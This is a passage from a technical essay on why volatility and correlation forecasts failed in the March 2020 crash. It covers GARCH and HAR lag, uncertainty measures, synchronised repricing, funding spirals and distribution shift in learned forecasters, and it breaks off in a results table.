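These are averages, and a single path can differ from them by chance. If volatility is 4% and shocks are normally distributed, the return is smaller than 1% in either direction on about one day in five. When that happens on the first day of a crisis, the GARCH forecast doesn't rise. HAR avoids this problem because its input is realized volatility.

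### How fast a forecast should react

The weights are estimated from past data and differ considerably between samples. For the S&P 500 up to November 2003, Engle estimated a weight of 0.055 on the latest squared return and 0.941 on the previous forecast. *Univariate Volatility Modelling* (Danielsson, 2026) reports weights of 0.155 and 0.802 for January 2012 to July 2026. Five days after the same jump from 1 to 16, the forecast is 4.7 with Engle's weights and 8.8 with Danielsson's.

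Danielsson also reports the half-life of a shock, which is the time it takes for half of its effect on the variance forecast to disappear. In data that end in December 2019, the half-life is 10 days. Extending the sample to July 2026 raises it to 17, so a forecaster who relied on the earlier estimate would have expected turbulence to fade faster. Re-estimating the model during the first week of the crash would not have fixed this, because five new observations hardly change the estimates of a GARCH model, which Danielsson suggests may need at least 500.

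A model that reacts faster to a crisis also overreacts more to chance moves in calm markets. Raising α to 0.30 and lowering β to 0.68 would raise the variance forecast after one day of stress from 2.5 to 5.5. But it would also raise the forecast after a 2% move in calm markets from 1.3 to 1.9, and such moves happen by chance about one day in 22. Calm days far outnumber the first days of crises, so a model fitted to the whole record will usually react to a crisis with some delay.

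Large falls tend to predict more volatility than rises of the same size, so some versions of GARCH give them extra weight. In the version that Engle fitted to the S&P 500, a 4% fall adds about 1.7 to the next day's variance forecast, while a 4% rise adds about 0.5. This small change to the model helps at the start of a crash, when prices are falling.

Even this model underestimated how often extreme returns occur. For each of more than 10,000 days, Engle drew a band extending three forecast standard deviations either side of zero. If shocks were normally distributed, 29 returns should have fallen outside the band, but 75 did. He had fitted the model to the same days, so it would probably have done worse at forecasting new ones.

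### Does "uncertainty rose" explain anything?

People often blame the failed forecasts of March 2020 on a rise in uncertainty. Economists measure uncertainty in several ways, and whether the rise explains the errors depends on which measure people mean.

In *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, Bloom (2009) identified 17 spikes in American stock market volatility since 1962. Many followed a recognisable event, such as the assassination of President Kennedy or the attacks of 11 September 2001. He was mainly interested in how firms then postpone hiring and investment until they know more.

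Jurado, Ludvigson and Ng (2015), in *Measuring Uncertainty*, objected that a series can become more volatile without becoming harder to forecast. They define uncertainty about a variable $y$ as the volatility of the part that nobody could forecast from the information available:

$$U_t(h) = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(y_{t+h} - \mathbb{E}_t\, y_{t+h}\right)^2\right]}$$

Averaged over 132 mostly macroeconomic series, their measure shows only three big episodes of high uncertainty between 1959 and 2011, all around deep recessions, and lacks most of Bloom's 17 spikes. A stock market crash is evidently different from a rise in uncertainty about the economy, although the two coincided in 2008 and 2020.

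For tomorrow's return, $U_t(1)$ is $\sigma_t$, and its square is the forecast difficulty. Under this definition, "errors rose because uncertainty rose" means that even the best possible forecast would have had larger errors. This implies that the forecaster was not to blame, so the claim needs evidence other than the size of the errors, which would make the argument circular.

*COVID-Induced Economic Uncertainty* (Baker, Bloom, Davis and Terry, 2020) tracked three measures during the first weeks of the pandemic: stock market volatility, the frequency of newspaper articles about economic uncertainty, and business surveys of how unsure firms were about their own prospects. All three rose enormously. Volatility does little to explain errors in stock market forecasts, because it reflects the same price moves. The other two measures come from outside the market, but the newspaper measure isn't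 fully independent of it, because journalists write more about uncertainty after share prices fall sharply.

One can test whether such a measure adds anything by comparing the average squared standardised error on days when the measure was high the previous evening with the average on days when it was low. If the volatility forecast already reflected everything relevant, both averages should be about one. Suppose they are 1.5 on 100 high days and 1.0 on 100 low days. With normal shocks and correct volatility forecasts, the difference would have a standard error of 0.2, so a difference of 0.5 is hard to attribute to chance. The measure then contained information that the volatility forecast had missed. If all 100 high days come from one crisis, though, the evidence is much weaker than the standard error implies.

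If the two averages are equal, "uncertainty" is another name for the volatility already in the forecast. In that case, the spread of the virus and the measures taken against it caused the larger moves, and an account of the errors should include these causes and when forecasters could have known about them.

### Why month-ahead forecasts suffer more

In *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, Brownlees, Engle and Kelly tested ARCH-family models on share indices and exchange rates, and checked whether the models broke down in the second half of 2008. To their surprise, one-day-ahead forecasts approximated the volatility of the crisis well. For horizons of up to a month, they claim only that the volatility that followed should have been within risk managers' 1% confidence intervals. A forecaster could have known that volatility that high was possible, but her central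 forecast may still have been far too low.

Much of the gap between horizons comes from forecasts issued before the jump, as with Log-HAR's month-ahead losses in March 2020. A forecaster who predicts one day ahead has one such forecast outstanding when the jump occurs, while one who predicts 22 trading days ahead has 22.

If the stress in the worked example lasts 22 days, the loss on the one-day forecasts is 12.2 on the first day and smaller on each later day, averaging about 1.0. The 22-day forecasts for the same days were all made in the calm period, when the model predicted a variance of 1 at every horizon, so their loss is 12.2 every day. Both sets of forecasts come from the same model with the same parameters.

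The long forecasts are also slow to come down. In GARCH, the forecast for a day $k$ days ahead is

$$1 + (\alpha + \beta)^{k-1}\left(\hat{\sigma}_t^2 - 1\right)$$

After ten days of stress, the next-day forecast is 10.0 and the forecast for 22 days ahead is 6.9. If the stress ends the next day, month-ahead forecasts will still be too high for weeks. Boetti and Nunes's results are consistent with this: the turbulence of 2018 and the first wave of the pandemic both stand out more clearly in their longer forecasts.

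Because so many forecasts were issued before the jump, the way an evaluator assigns them to periods also matters. Brini sorted them by target date, so a forecast issued in mid-February 2020 for a day in mid-March counts towards the later period. Sorting by issue date would move that forecast, and its huge loss, to the period before the pandemic. Either choice is defensible, but sorting by target date shows when the errors hurt users, while sorting by issue date shows when the forecaster lacked information.

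Long-horizon forecasts may also suffer because shocks seem to last longer in crises. *Memory, Roughness, and Information Persistence in Financial Markets* (Deep, Appiah and Rachev, 2026) estimated how slowly the correlation between past and present volatility fades for 115 American shares from 2001 to 2026. Volatility became markedly more persistent in the 2008 crisis and the COVID period. Adding measures of persistence to HAR moderately improved its forecasts, mostly at longer horizons and during market stress. Most of the gain came from including the persistence of other shares and letting the effect vary with stress, while a share's own persistence added less.

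These estimates are hard to interpret. The two standard methods give average memory parameters of 0.226 and 0.440. Under the usual approximation, the correlation at 22 days is about 18% of the correlation at one day with the first estimate and about 69% with the second. Deep and colleagues also acknowledge the objection that a few abrupt changes in the level of volatility can look like long memory. A single jump from 1% to 4% in the middle of a sample would have this effect, since every day in the second half would then resemble its neighbours.

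### What option prices add

GARCH and HAR use only past prices. Option traders also know that an election is on Tuesday or that a country has closed its schools, so Engle expected their volatility forecasts to be better. In his comparison, the VIX was generally a little above the GARCH forecast for the same month. Some of that gap may reflect the traders' extra information. The rest comes from payment for risk and from simplifying assumptions behind the index, including that prices move continuously, without jumps.

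The VIX was far too low at the start of the 2020 crash but nearly right a month later. Its close of 14.4 on 19 February implied moves of about 0.9% a day, but the root mean square of the S&P 500's daily returns over the next 22 trading days was 5.3%. Its close of 61.59 on 23 March implied about 3.9% a day, and the root mean square over the next 22 trading days was 3.6%. Option prices adjusted quickly once the news arrived, but traders in February had not foreseen it.

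A model's weight on option-implied volatility can also adjust too late. *GNAR-HARX Models for Realised Volatility* (2025) describes an extension of HAR that includes implied volatility. The weight on implied volatility was small for most of the sample and grew noticeably when the model was refitted on 23 March 2020, after the VIX had peaked. The fitted model followed the turbulence reasonably well but underestimated the most extreme peaks.

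### Price jumps and noisy measurements

A price jump is a sudden move in one asset's price, usually on a single piece of news, and it need not mean that volatility has changed. Suppose a share falls 4% on an announcement and then goes back to moving 1% a day. Under the weights used above, GARCH raises its variance forecast from 1 to 2.5, as it would at the start of a crisis, because its only new input is the size of the day's return. The next day's QLIKE loss is 0.32 if the fall was a one-off and 3.5 if volatility has risen to 4%.

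Prices within the day can help distinguish a jump from a general rise in volatility. In a day with 77 five-minute moves of 0.1% and one of 3%, realized variance (the sum of the squared moves) is 77 × 0.01 + 9 = 9.77, nearly all of it from the one large move. Multiplying the size of each move by the size of the next and adding up the products gives only 1.35 if the large move comes in the middle of the day, because its neighbours are small. Econometricians call this sum bipower variation when it is scaled by π/2, a factor that suits normally distributed moves. A large gap between the two numbers points to a jump. When volatility has risen, most of the moves are large and both numbers go up.

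Such measures are estimates, and so is realized volatility. If volatility is constant during the day, realized variance computed from 78 five-minute returns has a standard error of √(2/78), or 16%, of the true variance. The standard error therefore grows with the variance, from 0.16 when the true variance is 1 to 2.6 when it is 16.

The percentage error can grow too, because volatility is often uneven within stressful days. If six of the 78 intervals produce half of the day's variance, the standard error rises to 30%. Trading halts remove some intervals, and wider gaps between buying and selling prices add spurious price moves to the rest.

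When the data are good, measurement noise accounts for only a small part of the recorded QLIKE loss. Even a perfect forecast has a positive average loss when the outcome is noisy, roughly half the squared percentage error of the measurement. That is 0.013 on the even day and 0.045 on the uneven one, compared with about 0.2 for Log-HAR's one-day forecasts in Brini's comparison. Noise does more harm in a model's inputs, as it did in the extended HAR models after March 2020.

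Squared daily returns are a far worse benchmark for variance forecasts. With normal shocks, even a perfect forecast has an average QLIKE of 1.27 against them, in both calm and stressed markets, and explains at most a third of their variation. Bollerslev recalls that many researchers in the 1990s doubted GARCH because its forecasts explained almost none of the daily variation in squared returns. He and Torben Andersen showed that the forecasts were better than they looked by replacing squared daily returns with sums of squared intraday returns, which raised the share explained to as much as 50%.

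### Telling lag from noise in an error record

A forecaster who reacts too slowly and one whose errors are random can have the same average loss. The order of the errors tells them apart. For each day, take the logarithm of realized variance divided by forecast variance, which is positive when the forecast was too low. These are two invented records from an eight-day episode:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
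|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | +1.4 | +0.9 | +0.5 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| Forecaster B | −0.2 | +1.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Both rows contain the same eight errors in different orders, so both forecasters have an average QLIKE of 0.43. But A's forecasts are too low for four days and then too high for four, as expected if they lag a rise and fall in volatility. The correlation between one day's error and the next day's is 0.58 for A and 0.01 for B.

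A's errors were partly avoidable in principle. After an error of +1.4, the correlation suggests that the next error will be about +0.8, so A could have multiplied the next variance forecast by about 2.25. Adjusting for yesterday's error would not reduce B's errors, though better inputs or a better measure of the outcome might.

Eight days are too few to rule out that A's correlation of 0.58 is due to chance, because with random errors the correlation would have a standard error of about 0.35. It is better to estimate the correction on one episode and test it on another, because a rule chosen after looking at March 2020 will improve the forecasts for March 2020. The correction should also not make forecasts worse in calm periods, as faster reactions usually do.

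At longer horizons, such as 22 trading days, the check should treat only correlation between errors at least that far apart as evidence of avoidable lag. These forecasts will have long runs of errors with the same sign even if nobody could have done better, because a single surprise affects all the forecasts already issued. For the same reason, the first error after a surprise should not count against a one-day-ahead forecaster, unless option prices or the news had already given a warning. Her errors on the second and third days are a fairer test.

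## When all assets reprice together

When a forecaster covers 50 shares, some of her errors usually cancel out because some shares beat her forecasts while others fall short. In a crash, nearly all the shares fall short on the same day. This is synchronised repricing, in which most assets move sharply at the same time for common reasons. It makes the forecast error on a portfolio grow faster than the errors on the individual assets in it.

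### What shared errors do to an average

Suppose the errors on $N$ assets all have standard deviation $s$, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error then combines $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{N s^2 + N(N-1)\rho s^2}{N^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Adding assets shrinks the second term in the brackets but not the first. The average error is also the forecast error for a portfolio that holds equal amounts of each asset.

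A convenient summary is the effective number of independent assets, the number of uncorrelated assets whose average error would vary just as much:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$$

With 50 assets, let the correlation rise from 0.2 to 0.7 while volatility doubles.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of each error | 1% | 2% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.2 | 0.7 |
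| Standard deviation of the average error | 0.46% | 1.68% |
| Effective number of independent assets | 4.6 | 1.4 |

In stress, the error on each asset doubles, but the error on the portfolio grows 3.6 times, because higher volatility multiplies it by 2 and higher correlation by 1.8. Covering more assets hardly helps. Going from 50 assets to 500 raises the effective number of independent assets from 4.6 to 5.0 in calm markets and leaves it at 1.4 in stress.

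The mean squared error across assets behaves differently because squared errors can't cancel. Its expected value is $s^2$ whatever the correlation, but a higher correlation makes it less reliable. If the errors are jointly normal, the correlation between two squared errors is $\rho^2$. The standard deviation of one day's mean squared error across the 50 assets is then 34% of its expected value when $\rho$ is 0.2 and 100% when $\rho$ is 0.7. On a day of stress, when $\rho$ is 0.7, an average over 50 assets is about as informative as an average over two independent assets.

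### Why measured correlations rise with volatility

Forbes and Rigobon (1999) found in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* that the Hong Kong stock market's average correlation with 27 other markets rose from 0.20 before its October 1997 crash to 0.53 in the month from 17 October. Economists had usually treated such a rise as evidence of contagion, meaning that the links between markets had become stronger. Forbes and Rigobon objected that correlations rise with volatility even when those links have not changed.

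Suppose the return $y$ on one market depends on the return $x$ on the market where the shock starts:

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon$$

Let $\beta$ be 0.5, the variance of $x$ be 1 and the variance of $\varepsilon$, the part of $y$ that has nothing to do with $x$, be 0.75. The variance of $y$ is then 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 and the correlation is 0.5. Now let the variance of $x$ rise fivefold while nothing else changes. The covariance rises to 2.5 and the variance of $y$ to 2, so the correlation is 2.5/√(5 × 2) = 0.79. A move of one point in $x$ still moves $y$ by half a point, but $\varepsilon$ now makes up a smaller share of the movements in $y$. In general,

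$$\rho_{\text{stress}} = \rho\sqrt{\frac{1+\delta}{1+\delta\rho^2}}$$

where $\delta$ is the proportional increase in the variance of $x$, here 4.

The same arithmetic applies if $x$ is a common factor, such as news about a pandemic, and $y$ is an asset exposed to it. The correlation between two such assets rises slightly more. If the factor accounts for half of each asset's variance, a fivefold rise in the factor's variance raises their correlation from 0.5 to 5/6, or about 0.83.

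Solving the formula for $\rho$ gives the correction. It lowers Hong Kong's average correlation with the other markets during the turmoil from 0.53 to 0.32, and reduces the number of markets with a statistically significant increase from 15 to one (Italy). The title's "no contagion" is still stronger than these results justify, because the corrected average rose from 0.22 to 0.32 and a single month of data can't rule out large increases. France's corrected correlation rose from 0.25 before the crash to 0.60 during the turmoil, and even that increase was not statistically significant.

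The correction also assumes that the shock travels in one direction and that no third influence moves both markets. Rigobon warns in a later review, *Contagion, spillover and interdependence*, that omitted common influences and feedback between markets, combined with changing volatility, produce biases that vary over time. The original formula is hard to apply to March 2020 because the pandemic hit every market and no single market was the source.

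For the 50 assets, it is more useful to split the variance of each error into a common part, $\rho s^2$, and an asset-specific part, $(1-\rho)s^2$. The common part rises from 0.2 to 2.8, or 14 times, and the specific part from 0.8 to 1.2, or 1.5 times. Both changes can occur without any change in how sensitive each asset is to the common factor. The portfolio's error is still 3.6 times as large, so the uncorrected correlation of 0.7 is the right one for calculating portfolio risk. The corrected correlation is useful only for judging whether the links between assets have changed.

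### Correlation in falling markets

A similar bias appears when researchers select days or months by the size of the return. Longin and Solnik (2000), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, consider two markets with normally distributed returns and a constant correlation of 0.5. The correlation is 0.21 in the half of the sample where the first market moves least and 0.62 in the other half.

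They therefore compared real markets with what a normal distribution would imply. Using monthly returns from 1959 to 1996 for the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan, they estimated the correlation between returns beyond various thresholds. For the United States and Britain, whose correlation over all months was 0.52, they found the following.

| Distance from the mean return | Correlation, falls | Correlation, rises | Implied by a normal distribution |
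|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 5 points | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 8 points | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 10 points | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.21 |

Longin and Solnik find that large rises are about as correlated across markets as the normal distribution implies, while large falls are much more correlated. When they set a separate threshold for each market, the correlation between the United States and the other four countries averages 0.505 for large falls and 0.124 for large rises. The difference is significant for every country except Japan. These estimates rest on only 16 to 25 large monthly falls per market, but the October 1987 crash can't be the whole explanation, since Britain alone had 19 months with returns below −10%. They conclude that falling markets raise correlation and that volatility by itself does not.

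Ang and Chen, in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found the same asymmetry within the United States. When a portfolio of shares and the whole market both fall, their correlation is on average 11.6% higher than a normal distribution implies. When both rise, the correlation is indistinguishable from the value that distribution implies. The asymmetry is larger for small companies but also significant in traditionally defensive sectors such as utilities.

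A larger common factor that was equally likely to push prices up or down would raise correlation in both rising and falling markets, so it can't explain the asymmetry. Forbes and Rigobon's objection could still explain some of it, because volatility is usually higher when prices fall. Longin and Solnik cite work by Ang and Bekaert in which a GARCH model that included this effect failed to reproduce the asymmetry. Of the models Ang and Chen tested, those that switch between regimes came closest, but none fully explained it.

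Correlations in falling markets therefore seem to be higher than a fixed correlation and normally distributed returns would produce. It is unclear how much of the excess comes from stronger links between assets and how much from a common factor that is more volatile in bad times.

### Common news and funding spirals

The simplest reason assets fall together is that the same news affects them all. A lockdown lowers the expected profits of airlines, banks and oil companies on the same day. Bua and Trecroci (2017), in *International Equity Markets Interdependence*, found that long spells of high volatility in international share indices always coincided with economic slowdowns. We would expect this if common news drives the indices, although the timing alone doesn't show what caused what.

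Forced selling can spread losses further, even to assets that the news barely affects. Brunnermeier and Pedersen model this process in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*. Traders such as hedge funds and dealers normally buy when others need to sell, which keeps prices close to what the assets are worth. They borrow most of the purchase price and pay the rest, called the margin, from their own capital.

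A fund with $10 million of its own money and a margin requirement of 10% can hold $100 million of assets. If prices fall 3%, its assets are worth $97 million and its capital is down to $7 million. That supports only $70 million of assets, so the fund has to sell $27 million. The sale pushes prices down, which causes new losses and further sales. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this a loss spiral.

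A margin spiral can force the fund to sell even more. Lenders who see prices swing may not know whether the cause is bad news or temporary selling pressure, so they ask for more margin to protect themselves. If the requirement rises to 15%, the fund's $7 million supports only $47 million of assets, and it has to sell about $50 million instead of $27 million. In October 1987, the margin on an S&P 500 futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000.

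A fund that loses money on shares has less capital for trading other assets, and it may sell bonds to meet its margin calls. Assets with little in common except their owners can then fall together. In the model, small losses barely matter while traders have plenty of capital, but when traders are close to their limit, a small additional loss can make trading dry up abruptly.

A price fall does not always lead to higher margins. If lenders know that the fall is temporary, they can lower margins because the expected recovery makes the loan safer. Brunnermeier and Pedersen cite evidence that fits their model. For example, convertible bond prices moved away from the bonds' underlying value after the hedge funds that usually trade them had lost capital. Such evidence supports the mechanism but does not show how much of any particular crash the mechanism explains.

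### The selling of safe assets in March 2020

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, distinguishes two phases in its *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020). From late February to early March, investors sold shares and bought government bonds, as they usually do in a crisis. In mid-March they sold government bonds as well, because they wanted cash. Companies feared losing their revenue, investors withdrew money from funds, and traders in derivatives had to post more margin. Dealers, who buy bonds to resell, absorbed the first sales but then reached limits on how much they could hold.

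This changed the sign of a correlation that many portfolios rely on. Suppose a portfolio is 60% shares, with a typical forecast error of 4%, and 40% government bonds, with a typical forecast error of 1%. The portfolio's typical error is 2.3% if the two errors have a correlation of −0.4, and 2.6% if the correlation is +0.4. The shares alone would contribute 2.4%, so the bonds reduce the error in the first case and add to it in the second.

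A rolling correlation is slow to show such a change. The Financial Stability Board's charts mark 11 to 23 March, nine trading days, as the period of acute stress. The Board calculates the correlation between shares and bond yields over 20-day windows, so every window that includes all nine days also includes 11 others.

In the corporate bond market, many bonds hardly traded and their official prices were out of date. Some exchange-traded bond funds, which traded all day, had prices far from the estimated value of the bonds they held. The Financial Stability Board considers the funds' prices more accurate. Measuring a forecaster's errors against the official prices would make those errors seem smaller, later and less correlated with the errors on shares.

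The review documents the individual events better than the links between them, and it often says that one thing "may have" contributed to another.

| Proposed link | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals forced funds to sell | Investors took $125 billion from American prime money market funds, which lend short-term to companies and banks, in March, and a record $109 billion from bond funds in one week | How much these sales lowered prices |
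| Margin calls increased the need for cash | Most of the rise in initial margins came between 6 and 13 March | How many traders sold assets to pay them |
| Dealers could not absorb the sales | The amount on offer at quoted prices for ten-year US government bonds fell 93% from its February average | Whether regulation, the dealers' own risk limits or working from home mattered most |
| Leveraged investors made the fall in government bonds worse | Some leveraged investors and foreign holders sold large amounts | How much of the disruption their sales caused |

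The margin link may be weaker than the timing suggests, because the rise in initial margins amounted to only 2–3% of banks' available cash in the main markets. Daily payments to cover losses on existing contracts were larger, but they move cash between traders without changing the total. The role of hedge funds is disputed. *A Harvard Researcher Found Hedge Funds Weren’t to Blame for Treasury Market* (Idzelis, 2020) reports research that contradicts the view that they caused the turmoil in US government bonds.

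### What a price history leaves out

A model that uses only past prices has no direct information about traders' capital, margin requirements or withdrawals from funds. A 5% fall in share prices may fade quickly if traders have capital to spare, or set off forced selling if they are close to their limits. If both cases look the same in the price history, the model can only forecast something in between. Its data also contain few examples of forced selling.

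Past prices are still useful once the selling has begun, because volatility rises in many markets within days. Boetti and Nunes found that the better models using the volatility of linked indices had an average error 14% lower one day ahead, and more than 40% lower 22 days ahead, than a separate HAR model for each index. These models also used the same coefficients for all ten indices, while versions with separate coefficients often did worse than HAR. No version used shared coefficients without the links, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from information about other markets.

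In one type of network that Boetti and Nunes use, a link means that one index's volatility over the past 22 days helps to forecast another's. These networks had few links until the data included March 2020, and then many more. Boetti and Nunes interpret this as stronger spillovers in a crisis. But a common shock that raised volatility in all ten indices within a few days could produce the same links, even if no market had influenced another. In networks that use a different measure of spillovers, the number of links stayed roughly constant.

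Funding data might improve forecasts of volatility and correlation, but some of the data arrive too late. For example, some margin figures in the Financial Stability Board's review compare the first quarter of 2020 with the last quarter of 2019, so nobody had them in mid-March. Even timely data would probably improve return forecasts less, because traders who expected forced selling would sell first.

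### Checking an error record for shared errors

To check whether assets repriced together, an evaluator can plot two daily averages of their standardised errors. The average signed error shows when the assets moved together and in which direction, and the average absolute error shows when forecasts failed across many assets. Assets that trade in different time zones need errors measured over two days, or a shock that reaches New York after Hong Kong has closed will look like two separate events. Forbes and Rigobon averaged returns over two days for this reason.

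The next step is to estimate the correlation in each regime. With $N$ assets, a good approximation to the average correlation between pairs is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{NV - 1}{N - 1}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the average error divided by the average variance of the individual errors. This is an invented record for 50 assets:

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance of the standardised errors | 1.0 | 1.5 |
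| Standard deviation of their daily average | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| $V$ | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Estimated correlation | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The average variance of 1.5 in stress means the volatility forecasts were too low. An evaluator who forgot to divide by this variance would get an impossible correlation of 1.06.

Standardising the errors stops a few very volatile days from dominating the estimate, but it does not remove the effect that Forbes and Rigobon described. The correlation of the standardised errors still rises if the common factor becomes more important relative to everything else. Regressing each asset's error on the average error, separately for each regime, gives some idea of whether the links changed. The slopes always average one, so they can show that utilities became more sensitive relative to other shares, but not that all shares became more sensitive at once.

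To check whether the forecaster contributed to the correlation, an evaluator can repeat the calculation with a forecast of zero for every asset. If the result is also about 0.70, the shared errors came from the market. If it is only 0.55, she probably made the same mistake on many assets, such as predicting a rebound for all of them. That mistake would have to be large, because raising the correlation from 0.55 to 0.70 takes a shared error of about 0.7 times daily volatility, or 2 percentage points when volatility is 3%.

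Shared mistakes of that size are much more likely in volatility forecasts, which can all be too low on the first day of a crisis. The same check works for these forecasts, using the logarithm of the ratio of realized to forecast variance, and HAR instead of the zero forecast.

An episode of 22 days with 50 assets produces 1,100 errors. At a correlation of 0.7 between assets, the average of those errors is only about as precise as the average of 31 independent errors, so a test that treats all 1,100 as independent will greatly overstate statistical significance.

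## When a trained model's learned patterns stop holding

A learned forecaster, such as a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, derives its rule from past data. In a crisis, that rule can fail on days when a simple forecast still works. Excess error is the learned forecaster's loss beyond that of the simple forecast. The remedy depends on whether the inputs were unfamiliar, the relationship had changed, or the training data contained too few crises.

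### Unfamiliar inputs and changed relationships

Covariate shift means that the inputs change while their relationship to the outcome stays the same. Suppose tomorrow's volatility is on average 0.2 plus 0.8 times today's, in percent, and that volatility in the training data ranged from 0.5% to 3%. A decision tree sorts the training days into groups by their inputs and forecasts the average outcome of each group. If the top group holds the days above 2.5%, the forecast for any such day is about 2.4%. When volatility reaches 6%, the tree still forecasts about 2.4%, although the relationship implies 5%. A linear regression on the same data would correctly forecast 5%, but only because the relationship stays linear above 3%.

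Concept shift means the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes, even for familiar inputs. Suppose shares have usually recovered a tenth of a day's fall the next day, so a model forecasts a 0.2% gain after a 2% fall. During forced selling, shares that fall 2% instead lose another 0.2% on average the next day. The training data contain plenty of 2% falls, but the forecast now has the wrong sign. When daily volatility is 3%, the 0.4-point gap between the forecast and the average return raises the mean squared error by less than 2%, so the mistake is hard to detect from that measure.

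The same event can be a covariate shift for one model and a concept shift for another. If forced selling depends on traders' capital, a model that includes capital as an input will have an unusually low value for it. For a model that uses only past returns, the input may be an ordinary 2% fall, so the relationship between past returns and what follows appears to have changed.

Some models also distort extreme inputs. Chronos, a family of foundation models from Amazon, divides each series by its average absolute value and rounds the results to a fixed set of values. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) explains that these values stop at about 15 times the average by default. If a share has moved 0.5% a day on average over a long history, the model treats a 12% fall as a fall of about 7.5%.

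### Few crises to learn from

A training window of 1,000 trading days that ends on 19 February 2020 begins in early 2016, so it contains nothing from 2008. Some studies use an even shorter history. *Stock-level volatility forecasting using machine learning* (Pragadeeshwaran, Narayanan and Bhavadharini, 2026) compares GARCH models, a random forest and neural networks on ten American shares, with data that start in January 2018. A model tested on March 2020 with these data would have at most 26 months to train on.

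Adding assets gives a model more observations but hardly any more crises. The largest American training sample in Rahimikia and colleagues' study has 131 million daily returns, but they all come from 1990 to 2022. Shares fall together in a crash, so thousands of returns from one crash provide far fewer independent examples.

A model trained on few crisis days tends to underestimate how severe crises are. Suppose a tree must put at least 50 days in each group, but the training data contain only 20 crisis days. Any group that contains all the crisis days must also include at least 30 others. With 30 others, if the next day's variance averages 16 after the crisis days and 2 after the rest, the group's forecast is 7.6, less than half the average after crisis days.

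Scarcity also affects the choice of settings, such as the depth of a tree or the size of a network. In one of his checks, Brini chose the settings once a year by testing candidates on the most recent 250 days. This is sensible, but after a calm year it favours the settings that work best in calm markets.

### What one crash does to a fitted model

Once a crash enters the estimation window, the problem reverses and a few days can have too much influence. Take a linear model that forecasts tomorrow's return as $b$ times today's. Least squares gives

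$$b = \frac{\sum_t r_t\, r_{t+1}}{\sum_t r_t^2}$$

Suppose the window has 999 pairs of days with typical returns of 1% and no relationship between one day and the next. Then one real pair enters the window, from March 2020, when the S&P 500 fell 12% on the 16th and rose 6% the next day. The pair adds −72 to the numerator and 144 to a denominator of 999, so $b$ becomes −72/1,143, or −0.063. Its standard error is about 0.03, so the reversal would be statistically significant in a conventional test. The model then forecasts a small reversal after every move for the next 1,000 days, until the pair drops out of the window.

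On calm days this mistake adds only about 0.4% to the squared error, but daily return models often differ by less than that. A common defence is the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. With a threshold of 2%, it would reduce $b$ in the example to about −0.02. Rahimikia and colleagues use it for most of their linear models. They also cap training returns at ±100%, because a few extreme values can dominate squared error, but leave test returns uncapped. This cap is too wide to have changed the 12% fall.

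Volatility models are more exposed if they are fitted by minimizing squared error on the variance. When the forecast is 1% and volatility turns out to be 5%, the squared error is 576 on the variance scale, 16 on the volatility scale and 2.6 in logarithms. In Brini's comparison, HAR has almost the same one-day QLIKE loss as Log-HAR when he fits it to volatility, but a loss 19% higher when he fits it to variance. The extended HAR models, which fell far behind after March 2020, are all fitted to variance, so most of their one-day deficit over the full sample comes from how they are fitted, and less from their noisy extra inputs.

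The deficit also lasted about as long as the crash stayed in the 1,000-day window. The crash left that window in February and March 2024. The figures are one-day QLIKE losses divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. HAR-J is the HAR model with an added measure of price jumps.

| Model | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAR, fitted to volatility | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
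| HAR-J, fitted to variance | 1.02 | 1.84 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| HARQ, fitted to variance | 1.02 | 2.11 | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Noisy inputs in volatile markets could explain much of the jump in 2020. They are a poor explanation for 2023, when markets were calmer than in 2022 and both models did worse against Log-HAR. A crash still in the window would explain the 2023 result, although the yearly averages can't prove that this was the cause.

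### Learned volatility forecasters against Log-HAR

Brini also fitted three learned forecasters to each asset's own last 1,000 days and refitted them every 22 trading days. One day ahead, their losses averaged 1.17 times Log-HAR's for boosted trees, 1.14 times for a simple neural network and 1.05 times for an LSTM, a network designed for sequences. At five and 22 days, all three were at least about 20% worse than Log-HAR. On average, their forecasts were at least as close to the realized level as Log-HAR's, but they followed volatility's daily movements less closely.

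Christensen and colleagues had found that neural networks beat HAR one day ahead. They used longer training samples, but even with 1,000 days their networks performed about as well as Log-HAR or slightly better, so the amount of data can't fully explain why the two studies' results differ. The studies also used different assets, years and training targets, so it is too early to conclude that networks can't forecast the volatility of a single asset.

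Foundation models avoid the shortage of data on a single asset by training on many other series. Even so, only Tiny Time Mixers beats Log-HAR at every horizon, and its narrow lead disappears at one and five days when Brini corrects the average level of every model's forecasts. The other models don't seem to fall short because they are too small, since Tiny Time Mixers has fewer than a million parameters and Sundial, which only matches Log-HAR one day ahead, has 128 million.

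The 2020 results show how the models did in a year that included a crash. The figures are again QLIKE losses relative to Log-HAR's.

| Model | 1 day, 2019 | 1 day, 2020 | 22 days, 2019 | 22 days, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Time Mixers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
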